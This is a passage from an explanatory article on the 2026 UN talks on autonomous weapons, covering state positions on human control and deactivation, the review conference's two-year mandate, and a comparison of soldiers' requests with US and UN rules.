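The ICRC believes that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. It regards the draft's list of measures as a mandatory minimum. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asks for two rules beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To show the risk with other targets, it gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A kill switch would be less important under these rules, because the weapons most likely to need one would be illegal.

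Supporters of a treaty agree with much of this and stress the urgency. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns that armies will get used to these weapons before any law restrains them. Austria's delegate argued that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine the law of war. Sri Lanka's delegate was stricter than most and opposed describing control as "direct or indirect", arguing that "indirect" would let a machine attack unsupervised once its crew had programmed it.

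The US delegate named three things that the rules on attacks always require: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. The United States leaves out the ability to intervene or deactivate on the grounds that it is sometimes not feasible, not that human involvement is unimportant. This reasonably describes how armies use shells and missiles today. The argument's weakness is that designers can make intervention infeasible by leaving out the antenna, then cite that infeasibility as the reason the law doesn't require it.

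At a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He called human control an important element of compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. That would let Russia decide that a map and a target profile were sufficient human control for the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

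States other than the United States and Russia also make the military case against new rules. Israel's delegate called the listed measures practical tools rather than requirements and said that people can exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Türkiye said for the record that it did not regard the text as creating any new legal standard. Ukraine, which faces Russian autonomous drones every day and is building its own, nevertheless supported the clauses on control. Its delegate warned that some states would exploit a text that left control undefined.

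#### Two more years

All of this went to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the agreed elements, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties (55%). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties. Support for a binding treaty in general was wider, and Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for one. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had also approved a resolution in which 163 states, by the ICRC's count, called for negotiations on an instrument that need not be binding.

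None of these majorities was enough under the consensus rule. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes a failed proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiations.

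Diplomats blamed Russia far more than the United States. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that Russia stalled from the first day, while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the arms-producing countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and noted that a binding treaty remains possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. If the talks fail again, supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could contain a proper rule on deactivation, but Russia and the United States did not join the cluster munitions treaty and probably would not join this one.

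### The soldiers' requests beside the rules

The table compares what soldiers in the Picatinny survey asked for with the 2023 US directive and the UN draft of December 2025. The UN draft was more detailed than the text that states adopted.

| What soldiers asked for | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft of December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple and reliable equipment | Realistic tests and a readily understandable interface | Realistic tests and understandable interfaces |
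| Emergency stop or kill switch | Clear procedures to deactivate functions, with no time limit | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar device instead |
| Self-destruct device | Not required, though the weapon must end an attack it cannot keep within its limits | One of several ways to comply |
| Override of a single attack | A request to the operator, or an end to the attack, if the weapon cannot keep within its limits | No specific rule |
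| System status | Feedback to the operator | No specific rule |
| Lethality control | Limits on time and area that fit the commander's intentions | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks |
| Little extra burden | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The American directive does more for the soldier operating the weapon, because the Pentagon has to make weapons that its own people can use. The diplomats who wrote the UN draft were mainly trying to protect civilians, so it does more to limit what the weapon can attack.

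Neither gives soldiers a veto over each attack. The directive's rule about asking the operator applies when the weapon can't complete an attack within its limits, not when it has chosen the wrong target within them. Soldiers who would accept an autonomous weapon only if a human pulls the trigger are asking for more than any of these governments has offered.

The lack of a rule on burden could undermine the other rules. An army can comply with both texts by giving an operator a clear screen and a deactivation procedure, even if that operator must watch twenty drones. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model has the same gap, because a person who must approve every attack satisfies level 3 whether the requests come once an hour or once every ten seconds. A standard that reflected the soldiers' experience would limit how many weapons one person may supervise, or require tests of how often crews catch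 planted mistakes at the workload they will face.

The rules also differ in whom they protect. The law of war shields civilians, prisoners and the wounded from an attacker, but it has few rules protecting an attacker's own troops. If a robot shoots a soldier in its own platoon by mistake, Article 57 doesn't apply unless civilians are also in danger. The Pentagon's directive does cover this case, because it is meant to prevent any "unintended engagement", including force against people the commander or operator did not mean to target. The UN draft mentions unintended engagements once, as a reason for better interfaces, guidance and training. The soldier who wrote "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me" therefore depends mostly on national policy, which for American soldiers is the directive now under revision.
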